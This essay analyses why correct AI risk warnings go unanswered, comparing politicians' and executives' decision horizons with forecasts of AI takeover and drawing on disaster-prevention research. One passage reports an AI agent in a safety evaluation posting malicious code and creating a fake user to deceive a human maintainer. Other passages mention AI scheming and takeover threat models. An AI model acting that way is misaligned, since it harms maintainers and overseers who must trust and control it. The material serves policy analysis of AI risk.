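# Matching AI Risk Warnings to the Decision Horizons of Those Who Must Act

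## What a decision horizon is, and whose horizons matter for AI

A decision horizon is how far ahead the consequences of a decision count for the person making it. Suppose a researcher tells a member of the US House of Representatives, in early September of an election year, that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably cause serious harm in about five years. The member faces voters in two months. Acting on the warning would take time and money and might lose the member an industry's goodwill before the vote, while the harm would come only after two further elections. Members of Congress who heard warnings about AI in September 2026 were in roughly this position, with the midterm elections due on 3 November. Even if the researcher is right and the member agrees, the member may not act. Economists, political scientists and historians have studied this kind of inaction on disasters, tobacco,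 climate change and epidemics. AI is a more complicated case because some of the people giving the warnings now expect the harm much sooner than five years.

### Warnings, windows and focusing events

A *warning* is a message to someone able to act that a harm is likely, with some indication of when it will come and what could be done. The *lead time* is the time between the warning and the harm. An election, a contract or a funding round often sets the decision horizon, but the horizon can differ from the term of office. A senator with five years left may care mainly about a party primary next spring, and a minister who cares about a place in history may weigh consequences decades away. Terms are still the best proxy an outsider can measure.

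The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a *policy window* in a 1984 book on why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) gives a recent account of Kingdon's answer. He described three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, analysts and specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and shifts in public mood. A policy window is a short period in which the three streams meet, so that officials recognise a problem, a solution is ready and politicians are willing to adopt it.

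In 2015, Herweg and colleagues proposed splitting the window in two. An agenda window opens when a problem meets a workable solution, and it produces a proposal. A separate decision window must open before the proposal becomes law, and at that stage party numbers and veto powers matter. The distinction is useful for AI because making people worried, making them favour a policy and getting the policy adopted are three different achievements. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led the attention of members of Congress only when people were discussing AI's economic effects, not its ethical implications.

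A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland gives the fullest definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) set out in *During Disaster* and test against COVID-19. The event is sudden and relatively rare, and it causes harm or reveals possible future harm to a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland worked mainly from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the four subjects of his *After Disaster*. He called such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will move a government to act. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings regularly get on the policy agenda but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues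 add that the opportunity to change policy is short, lasting about as long as public and media interest.

AI fits the definition awkwardly, as an incident from 2026 shows. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a fake second user to argue that the code was reasonable. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the story as Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told it in Toronto that November. The episode was sudden and revealed a possible future harm, but it injured no identifiable community, and Christiano was still introducing it to a general audience in November.

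DeLeo and colleagues judged that COVID-19 fitted badly for a related reason: it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. Slow problems usually come to governments' attention through what Kingdon called indicators, which are statistics that steadily worsen. Indicators that accumulate quickly enough can have much the same effect as a disaster, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. Much of the evidence about AI consists of indicators, such as test scores and measurements of what models can do.

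### The clocks of those who can act

Elected politicians serve terms set by law, but for everyone else who can slow, shape or stop AI development, we have to look at how long people actually stay in their jobs.

Chief executives of companies in the world's main stock-market indices serve roughly seven to nine years on average. In O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index*, produced for the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, the 101 chief executives who left in the first half of 2026 had served an average of 9.0 years, against 6.6 years for those who left in the first half of 2025. The average for 2025 as a whole was 7.1 years. These averages change too much within a year to support a more precise figure. They are also a poor guide to any one company, and frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, are unusual in that founders run both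 Meta and Anthropic.

The length of an official's posting is harder to measure. According to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), turnover in the British civil service was 12.7% in 2023/24 and 8.9% in 2024/25, counting both people who left and people who changed department. Those rates imply a departure every eight to eleven years. Postings must be shorter than that, because the rates leave out moves within a department, on which the government publishes no data, and many officials feel they have to change jobs to win a promotion or a pay rise. In 2024 only about half of officials planned to stay in their organisation for three years or more. According to Markson's *‘Regrettable losses’ in senior civil service jump to 83%* (2025), the body that reviews senior officials' pay has warned that churn leaves too many posts with people who are still learning the job.

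The two investors' figures in the table are rules of thumb, not measured averages, from venture capital, which finances young companies in exchange for shares. A fast-growing company may raise money far more often.

| Who can act | What they can do about AI | Length of the clock | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | Pass statutes and budgets | 2 years, by law | January 2029 for members elected in November 2026 |
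| US president | Sign or veto statutes, issue executive orders | 4 years, by law | January 2029 |
| US Senate | Pass statutes, consent to treaties | 6 years, by law | January 2029, 2031 or 2033, depending on the seat |
| British parliament | Pass UK statutes | Up to 5 years, by law | Summer 2029 at the latest |
| British civil servant | Draft rules and carry them out | No official figure; about half plan to stay 3 years or more (Institute for Government) | Varies by person |
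| Chief executive of a large listed company | Decide what to build, release or delay | Roughly 7 to 9 years (Russell Reynolds Associates; O’Kelley and Combe) | When the board or the executive decides |
| Start-up between funding rounds | Choose how much to spend on safety before the next round | About 18 to 24 months, by custom | When the money runs low |
| Venture fund | Supply capital, sit on boards | About 10 years, by custom, often with extensions | On the date in the fund's agreement |

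### The dates that AI warnings now carry

Christiano told the Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records the accompanying definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and determine what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover is an extreme form of *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

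A few days later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano was more precise about the near term. He put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead without precautions that slow them down significantly. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the present course.

Others give later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Most of the gap comes from their disagreement about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research while the supply of computer chips stays roughly fixed, the better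 systems improve it further, and the loop runs long enough to fit roughly ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years.

Christiano's date is for a catastrophe, while Erdil's is for an economic change that might go well or badly. A legislator who hears "three years" from one expert and "2040" from another could easily take them for rival estimates of the same event. A median also leaves out the part of a forecast that matters most for a warning, the chance that the event comes early. Erdil's 2040 is more than two full Senate terms away, but Erdil's own 10 to 20% chance falls almost entirely within the present Congress and presidency and the one or two years after. An official who plans only for the median will ignore that chance, though few people would accept one as high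 in the design of a bridge.

Forecast dates also change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Patel recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November Patel expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. Most of that change took three months, so a forecast like this could have moved by several years while a warning based on it sat in a committee's files over one summer.

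### Why short timelines reverse the usual problem

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Its example is a rule that decides which models need extra safeguards by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when they answer, which such a rule does not measure. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the report's yearly edition could not keep up either, and that the team had begun to publish updates between editions.

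The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through. France, which had the same president throughout, first proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that France then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose such rules, partly to protect the French start-up Mistral.

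The kind of problem a warning poses depends on its lead time, the listener's horizon, and the time a remedy needs to take effect. If a harm is 25 years away, a president has a four-year term, and a law needs five years to take effect, the law would be working two decades before the harm, which leaves plenty of time. But the president would bear the political damage and someone else would get the benefit. Most theories of why correct warnings go unanswered start from this case.

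If the lead time is shortened to three years and nothing else changes, both the harm and the blame fall within the president's term, so the motive for leaving the matter to a successor largely disappears. But a law begun on the day of the warning would take effect two years after the harm, and one year after the president had left. Even a fully persuaded office-holder may therefore have no measure that would work soon enough.

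Christiano's forecast does not fit the second case perfectly. Three years from November 2026 ends in November 2029, some months after the current US presidential term ends and after the latest date the current British parliament can end. But he gives 10% to the coming year, which falls within the remaining term of nearly everyone whose term is fixed by law. On Erdil's median the older problem remains, with three US presidential elections still to come before 2040.

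If the short timelines are right, the decisions that matter most are those of people who can act without new legislation. Christiano's main request in the interview with Patel is that AI companies pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets against theft. A chief executive could order such a pause in a week. A president can also issue an executive order quickly, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly. Legislators can still help, mainly by passing laws in advance that give others the powers they would need in an emergency.

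Governments deciding how quickly to act face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A short lead time makes both mistakes more likely, since they have less time to gather evidence and to correct a bad rule.

A remedy that takes longer than one term must also survive a change in who holds office. Kraus describes what happened to AI safety after the 2024 US election. The United States had launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added task of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology. Kraus attributes only part of the change to the election, because France had already changed course and companies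 had been lobbying hard. A warning can also lose an official's support within a single term. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024, but by 2025, while still in office, he supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No study has followed a large number of AI warnings from the first message to the final decision, so the evidence on horizons comes mostly from elsewhere. Economists' formal models, which work out how officials and voters would behave given what they want, can show that delay is possible even when everyone is sensible and well informed, but not how often it happens for that reason. Election and budget records can show this because they cover thousands of votes and spending decisions, but they deal mainly with floods, storms and public works, where voters can see the damage. Studies of companies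 can link an executive's pay or remaining tenure to investment, but the same link may not hold for a founder who controls the votes.

Experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of wording. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message, so that any difference in their answers comes from the message. But they usually measure worry or support for a policy minutes after reading, which doesn't show whether a law will pass. Research on officials and on false alarms comes closer to the people who decide, though it often relies on what they remember or say about themselves.

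The histories of tobacco, climate and pandemic policy cover the whole process, from first warning to adopted law or failure. But each is a single case with many causes, so it is easy to wrongly credit a success to whichever tactic came just before it. The advice of people who warn for a living has a similar weakness, because they learn from the meetings they get and rarely from the ones they are refused.

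The record of AI warnings since 2023 is the only evidence about AI itself. It is short, and the outcomes of the gravest warnings are still unknown. Christiano's three-year period, for example, runs until November 2029.

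## Models of why a correct warning goes unanswered

An official can believe a warning and still have good reason, by the official's own standards, to ignore it. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and would avert a loss of 100. The loss can happen only once, with a 2% chance each year, and the measure takes effect as soon as the official pays for it. The official counts only losses that fall within the present term.

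### A measure that costs 10

If the yearly chance of the loss is p, the chance that it occurs within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T, and the measure averts an expected loss of 100 times that figure. At 2% a year, the averted loss is 4.0 over two years, 7.8 over four and 11.4 over six, so only the six-year official gains more than the measure's cost of 10. The break-even horizon is 5.2 years, so even a British government with a full five-year term ahead would fall just short, at 9.6. Over twenty years the measure averts 33, so society would get back more than three times what it paid.

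| Years the official counts | Loss averted at a 2% yearly chance | Loss averted at a 5% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 26.5 |
| 20 | 33.2 | 64.2 |

If the warning puts the yearly chance at 5%, the break-even horizon is a little over two years, so the four-year official acts and the two-year official narrowly does not. The timing of the warning therefore also matters within a single term. A four-year official who hears it in the first month will act, but the same official hearing it two years later, with only two years left, will not.

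Suppose the four-year official doubts the warning and thinks the true yearly chance is either 2%, the old estimate, or 5%, the new one. The measure is worth 7.8 if the old estimate is right and 18.5 if the new one is. Its expected value reaches 10 when the official thinks the new estimate has about a 21% chance of being right, so the person giving the warning does not have to convince the official that it is probably right.

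That credence can fall while nothing happens. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues that rational calculation often leads people to take too little care, and that one cause is good experience with a poorly understood risk. In the example, an official who begins with 25% credence in the 5% figure and then sees ten years without a loss should lower it to just under 20%. The official has applied the rules of probability correctly and has stopped funding the measure, although the danger has not changed.

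Suppose the measure takes three years to work. An official with a four-year horizon can then avert only a loss that strikes in the fourth year, and only if it has not struck already. If the yearly chance of loss is 5%, the official's gain from acting is 4.3. Warning of a higher chance raises the gain only up to a yearly chance of 25%, where the gain is 10.5. Above that the gain falls, because the loss will probably strike before the measure works. The official acts only if the yearly chance is between about 18.5% and 32%.

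A correct warning can go unanswered because of when the danger is expected, because the official does not believe the warning, or because the remedy takes too long to work. More evidence helps only with disbelief, so people who mistake every refusal for disbelief will keep collecting proof that does not change the decision. The official with a two-year horizon and a 5% danger already believes the warning, and would act if the cost of the measure fell from 10 to 9.5. The official with a four-year horizon who must wait three years for the remedy needs a faster one.

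The official in this example decides alone, but real officials and executives must also consider how voters, investors, opponents and competitors will react. Those reactions can block a measure even when the calculation supports it.

### Voters who cannot see a politician's motives

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) formally models elections in which voters are fully rational and politicians have private information about their own motives. The voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than is good for the voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

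An invented case, simpler than Gailmard and Patty's model, shows how voters can want a measure and still have good reason to replace the incumbent who funds it. Suppose 80% of politicians are faithful to their voters and 20% take a cut from contractors. The corrupt ones always fund the measure to get their cut. The faithful ones expect suspicion and fund it only 10% of the time. A voter who sees an incumbent fund the measure should then lower the probability that the incumbent is faithful from 80% to 29%. A challenger drawn from the same pool has an 80% chance of being faithful, so the voter has good reason to prefer the challenger. Faithful politicians foresee this and rarely fund the measure, which makes funding it look suspicious.

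In the worked example, the six-year official facing a 2% danger gained 11.4 for a cost of 10, a net gain of 1.4. If the voters' suspicion harms the official by more than that, the official does nothing.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters already know that prevention is underfunded, so telling them again changes nothing. They would need some assurance about why the politician wants the money. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes an experiment in which Andrews and colleagues tested something close to this. Leaders could exaggerate the cost of prevention to citizens, and the researchers varied whether leaders gained personally when citizens contributed too much. When leaders gained, citizens trusted them less and contributed less to prevention. This suggests that rules against personal gain could raise support for prevention without any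 new evidence about the danger, although the study shows only how people behave in an experiment with leaders they will never vote for.

The model assumes that voters notice prevention spending and draw conclusions from it. If most voters don't know what an incumbent spent, they cannot punish the incumbent for it, and something else must explain the low spending. Evidence that voters reward prevention would count against the model more directly, and *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports that Americans favour candidates who pursue it.

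### Managers who cut what investors cannot see

A similar trap can form inside a company, with investors in the place of voters. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers may cut good investments even though investors are rational and nobody is deceived. Many economists had argued that managers who care about the share price would never sacrifice long-term value, because rational investors would see through any trick.

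In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over time, and a temporary part, which is noise. Investors see only the total and use it to estimate the lasting part. Managers can raise this year's total by skimping on something that would have paid off later, and investors cannot see them do it. Stein's examples of such investments include extra staff time for clients and low prices that win market share. Both build future profit, but in the accounts they look like higher costs or weaker sales, whereas a new factory is visible to everyone.

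Stein treats the skimping as borrowing from next year's earnings at a bad rate of interest, which gets worse as managers borrow more. Managers also care about today's share price, perhaps because they fear a takeover or because the company must soon issue new shares. Stein represents this by assuming that they sell a fraction π of their shares after each year's results. They then borrow until

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

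where c′(b) is the amount of next year's earnings they give up for the last unit they add to this year's. The letter r stands for the return that shareholders require, and α₀, between 0 and 1, is the weight that investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, managers give up exactly 1 + r, which is the efficient amount.

For example, suppose shareholders require a 10% return and investors give this year's earnings a weight of one half. Each extra unit of earnings then raises the share price by five, because investors project half of it into every later year. If managers sell only 5% of their shares, c′(b) is 1.45, so they will turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 45%, even though shareholders would accept 10%.

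Investors work out how much managers will skimp on investment and discount reported earnings to match, so the skimping doesn't mislead them. But a manager who stopped skimping would report lower earnings, which investors would also discount, and the share price would fall. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if managers invested properly and investors took earnings at face value, but each manager would then gain by skimping.

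Suppose the measure that costs 10 is a hidden investment of this kind. With the figures above, paying for it lowers the company's share price by 50. Managers who sell a twentieth of their shares bear 2.5 of that on top of the 10, so the measure costs them 12.5. That is more than the 11.4 it was worth to someone counting six full years of losses at 2%.

Managers in Stein's model already know what they are sacrificing, so a correct warning gives them no new information. It would help more if investors could see the spending and recognise it as an investment. Safety work at an AI company might be hidden investment if it consists of staff time and postponed releases, but might not be if the company reports a separate safety budget that outsiders can check.

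Young companies are a partial exception. When a company's future depends on a product that does not exist yet, this year's earnings reveal little about that future, α₀ is close to zero, and managers have less reason to inflate earnings. With the other figures unchanged, the return managers demand falls from 45% to 16%. Stein repeats a money manager's joke about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But if investors instead judge an AI company by its user growth or its newest model's test scores, then by the same reasoning its managers have a motive to inflate those figures.

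Stein's model is hard to test because it predicts that managers will cut the investments that company accounts don't record. Share prices rise when companies announce new investments, and some economists took this as proof that managers do not underinvest. Stein replied that short-sighted managers approve only very profitable projects, so investors should welcome their announcements all the more. The model would be weakened if companies that did not fear a takeover or need new capital cut unrecorded investment as much as companies under those pressures.

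Stein's evidence comes from a single company. In 1980 the American chip maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology firms. Those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's own profits until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's spending on its own research grew faster than its sales. The timing fits Stein's argument, but Analog reported the new expenses on a separate line, where investors could see what they were, which should have softened the effect.

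### Avoiding blame

The traps in both models depend on something that voters or investors cannot see, but blame can stop an official from acting even when nothing is hidden. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Prevention appeals little to such voters because it imposes losses they can feel now, while its benefit is a disaster that never happens.

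Weaver described several ways politicians avoid blame. They keep awkward matters off the agenda, pass the buck, find a scapegoat, or jump on the bandwagon once a position becomes popular. An official who never formally receives a warning has the best defence, since nobody can say they ignored it. This may be why officials sometimes show friendly interest in a warning in private but send no written reply.

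Weaver offered no equations, but the worked example can express the argument. The four-year official facing a 5% danger gained 18.5 by acting, assuming the official would be blamed for the whole loss. If the official could shift half the blame onto a predecessor, an agency or a company, the gain would fall to 9.3. The official would still take all the blame for the cost of 10, having signed for it, so doing nothing would become the better choice.

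The same reasoning can work in favour of a warning. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish what officials do to avoid blame before an event from what they do after it. A public, dated warning to a named official changes the calculation beforehand, because the official can no longer plan to plead ignorance. In the example, someone who can shift only a quarter of the blame still gains 13.9 by acting, and so acts. The risk is that the official will choose the response that offers them the most protection, such as a committee or a consultation, over the one that most reduces the danger.

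Blame avoidance also leads politicians to give up discretion, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. A politician who expects blame whichever way a decision goes may prefer a rule that makes the decision automatically. This is one reason to think that officials who would refuse to take an action today might accept a trigger commitment, which is a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign of danger appears.

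Weaver (2013) added in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate. Politicians use such messages because people pay more attention to them. If one party turns a warning into an attack on the other, the warning may therefore gain public attention but lose the votes needed to pass a law.

Evidence against Weaver's theory of blame avoidance would include politicians regularly accepting visible losses for benefits that nobody would notice, or voters rewarding gains as strongly as they punish losses. But the theory can explain opposite behaviors, since inaction before a disaster and frantic activity after it both look like blame avoidance in hindsight. A fair test requires specifying in advance which choice will bring the official more blame, and then checking whether the official avoids it.

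### Rival laboratories and warnings that look like ploys

A listener has another reason to doubt a warning from a competitor, because the competitor gains if the listener slows down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) models this problem with two AI laboratories, each with a private early warning system that gives it some evidence about the risk from future AI systems. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

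One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a lag in which a system responds to a change only once the change is large. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high, and even a compelling warning does not lead the two labs to act together. The other result is that a lab can undermine its rival's trust in whatever the two share by disclosing evidence selected to make the danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

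Suspicion of the source can stop a listener from acting on a correct warning. In the worked example, the four-year official needed at least 21% credence in the 5% figure to act. Suppose a listener with the same costs and horizon starts at 10%, and a rival then warns that the danger is 5%. If the rival would give that warning only when it was true, the listener should believe it. If there is a 42% chance that the rival would give it even when the true figure was 2%, the listener's credence rises only to about 21%, just enough to act. Above 42%, the listener should ignore the warning, even though it may well be correct.

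This is a particular problem for early warnings because the lab furthest ahead is likely to see a new danger first, when its rivals are least able to check the claim and have the most to gain by catching up. The paper also examines whether labs could game current early warning systems. It proposes a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about AI scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

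The explanation would be much weaker if labs raced even when they believed a rival's warning, as other models published in 2026 predict. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, so it can race without doubting the warning. In the worked example, the measure was worth 18.5 over four years at 5%. A lab that bore a third of the loss would value it at only 6.2 and would not pay 10 for it.

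In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through AI takeoff in 18 months. A common rule on how much each lab may put into research would stretch it to 69 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not cap speed. Gan finds that labs would race just as fast under it because the reward for getting ahead stays the same. Although the durations depend on Gan's choice of figures, the logic does not, and it implies that better warnings alone would change little.

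Trust also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), but the question is whether a rival will stop rather than whether its evidence is honest. When the risk is low compared with the profits from more powerful technology, each firm prefers to keep going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. A correct warning can therefore turn a contest into a coordination problem, which the firms may still fail to solve. The outcome depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is rational. With low trust, the firms race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and either outcome can sustain itself. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

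More transparency between the firms does not always help. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Fudenberg and Koh's finding that transparency is "double-edged". A firm that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to see, so at intermediate levels of trust more transparency can make both firms wait for the other to stop. Transparency supports an agreement to stop only when detection is fast enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal systems only after a delay, once the firm deploys them, so a firm could appear to have paused while it continued to advance in private.

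How labs respond to a shared warning would help distinguish these explanations. If they slowed down as soon as they could check each other's evidence, the obstacle had been suspicion of the warning. If they waited until they could confirm that a rival had stopped, the obstacle was the coordination problem Fudenberg and Koh describe. If they accepted the evidence, could see their rivals stop and still kept racing until a common limit bound them, they would be behaving as Gan's model predicts.

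## Evidence from elections, budgets and voters

If voters distrust politicians who spend on prevention, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, election returns should show it. Disaster spending is a good test because American counties report their votes separately and receive very different amounts of federal disaster money from one election to the next.

### What voters rewarded, 1988 to 2004

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 US counties. They matched each county's vote with the disaster damage it had suffered and the federal money it had received in the three years before. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from prevention, which they call preparedness. Preparedness included flood-control works, firefighter training and hurricane planning.

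Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $5 per person for the 1988 election to $68 for the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding a new programme of firefighting grants that dealt mostly with terrorism.

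Counties that flood often differ from counties that don't, and a president's popularity rises and falls nationwide. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself over time and removed the changes that all counties shared in a given election. They also controlled for the damage and the previous vote. They could then test whether the president's party did unusually well where recent government spending had been unusually high.

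Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending was not associated with a gain. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error is consistent with a reward at most about one-seventh as large as the reward for relief.

The size of the relief effect is somewhat uncertain because presidents do not hand out relief at random. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for the previous vote, but a similar pattern would appear if the White House sent money to places where its support was already growing. Preparedness spending did not favor the president's supporters in this way, so the objection is weaker against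 the finding that voters ignored that spending.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the savings that voters were passing up. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and was followed by about $49 million less damage in the next cycle, a saving of $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences keep working after that, so they added the later savings, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, and arrived at about $15 per dollar. The margin of error implies a range of about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar will save less if governments fund the most urgent projects first, though even $3 would be a good return.

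Why did voters ignore such good value? Healy and Malhotra tested several answers:

- Voters might credit a project to the wrong president. But they did not reward projects that began and ended within a single presidential term.
- They might remember only recent spending. But spending in the final year before the election had about the same effect as spending over all three years.
- They might notice only big projects. But larger projects earned no more than small ones.

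Healy and Malhotra did find support for one explanation. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to people, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we cannot tell from the data whether voters dislike prevention or simply reward direct payments. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of media coverage, so they could not check whether voters had heard about the spending.

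### What Americans say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". In an April 2026 study in the *Journal of Politics*, Gilens and colleagues object that nobody had asked the voters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using nonrandom samples weighted to resemble the population.

They explained the difference between relief and prevention, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which the government should put first. Respondents chose prevention by 69% to 20%, with majorities even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. They then read nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for relief. Reading the opposing arguments lowered support for each by a similar amount, and prevention kept its lead.

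People sometimes give survey answers that they think sound responsible. To check for this, the researchers first asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, without mentioning prevention. About 30% wrote about prevention and 33% about relief. Support for spending more on prevention fell 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as the pandemic receded, but people still preferred it to relief.

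The survey is also some evidence against Gailmard and Patty's explanation, since respondents did not find the risk of misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief. But distrust of a particular politician may be stronger than a general worry about waste.

The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra comes from an experiment in which each respondent rated four hypothetical governors running for re-election. The governors differed in whether they had increased spending on prevention or relief, and respondents learned that the increases had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

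Gilens and colleagues found twelve state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Eleven were referendums that legislatures put to voters at general elections, and 82% of those passed, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With only eleven cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Legislatures also choose when to hold these votes, sometimes soon after a disaster. The record therefore shows little more than that prevention measures are not unusually unpopular with voters. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) goes too far in presenting the referendums as evidence that Americans vote for *candidates* who favour prevention, because the referendums were votes on measures and the candidates in the study were imaginary.

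In an earlier survey for *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave preparedness 48%. Because this share is significantly below half, they took it as a sign that the public is lukewarm about preparedness. Gilens and colleagues took the same number as strong support. Actual budgets support their reading, since preparedness received only about 6% of the federal money in Healy and Malhotra's data. But people with no firm opinion may also split a budget roughly in half, so 48% is weak evidence of a strong preference.

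Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether voters underrate prevention, using 2,618 respondents across all versions of the survey. They told one group that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. This information raised the amount people allocated to preparedness by only about $5 million, from a base of $44 million. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference to what people wanted, but more patient people favoured preparedness somewhat more.

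Officials misjudge voters too. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and information about past losses could increase its support for preparedness. Legislators were open to spending more, but said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on this research, legislators typically assume the public cares more about relief, and put relief first because they expect it to help them win re-election.

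### Votes cast and preferences stated

The conflict is narrower than it first looks, because the studies asked people to do different things with different information.

| Study | What people did | What they knew about the spending | Result for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Voted for president, 1988 to 2004 | Not measured | No reward, though relief earned votes |
| Gilens and colleagues, experiment | Rated imaginary governors, 2021 | The researchers told them | 3.3 times the reward for relief |
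| Gilens and colleagues, referendums | Voted on 11 state measures, 1990 to 2022 | The measure was on the ballot | 82% passed, against 75% of all referendums |
| Bechtel and Mannino | Divided an imaginary $100 million | The question set the choice | Median share of 48% |

Gilens and colleagues think voters don't reward presidents for disaster preparation mainly because they don't hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a strengthened levee rarely gets coverage. Officials who believe that voters don't care about such work also have little reason to publicise it. Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (2023) reports research by Steven Rogers that fits this account, finding that most people do not know who their state legislators are, let alone what they have done.

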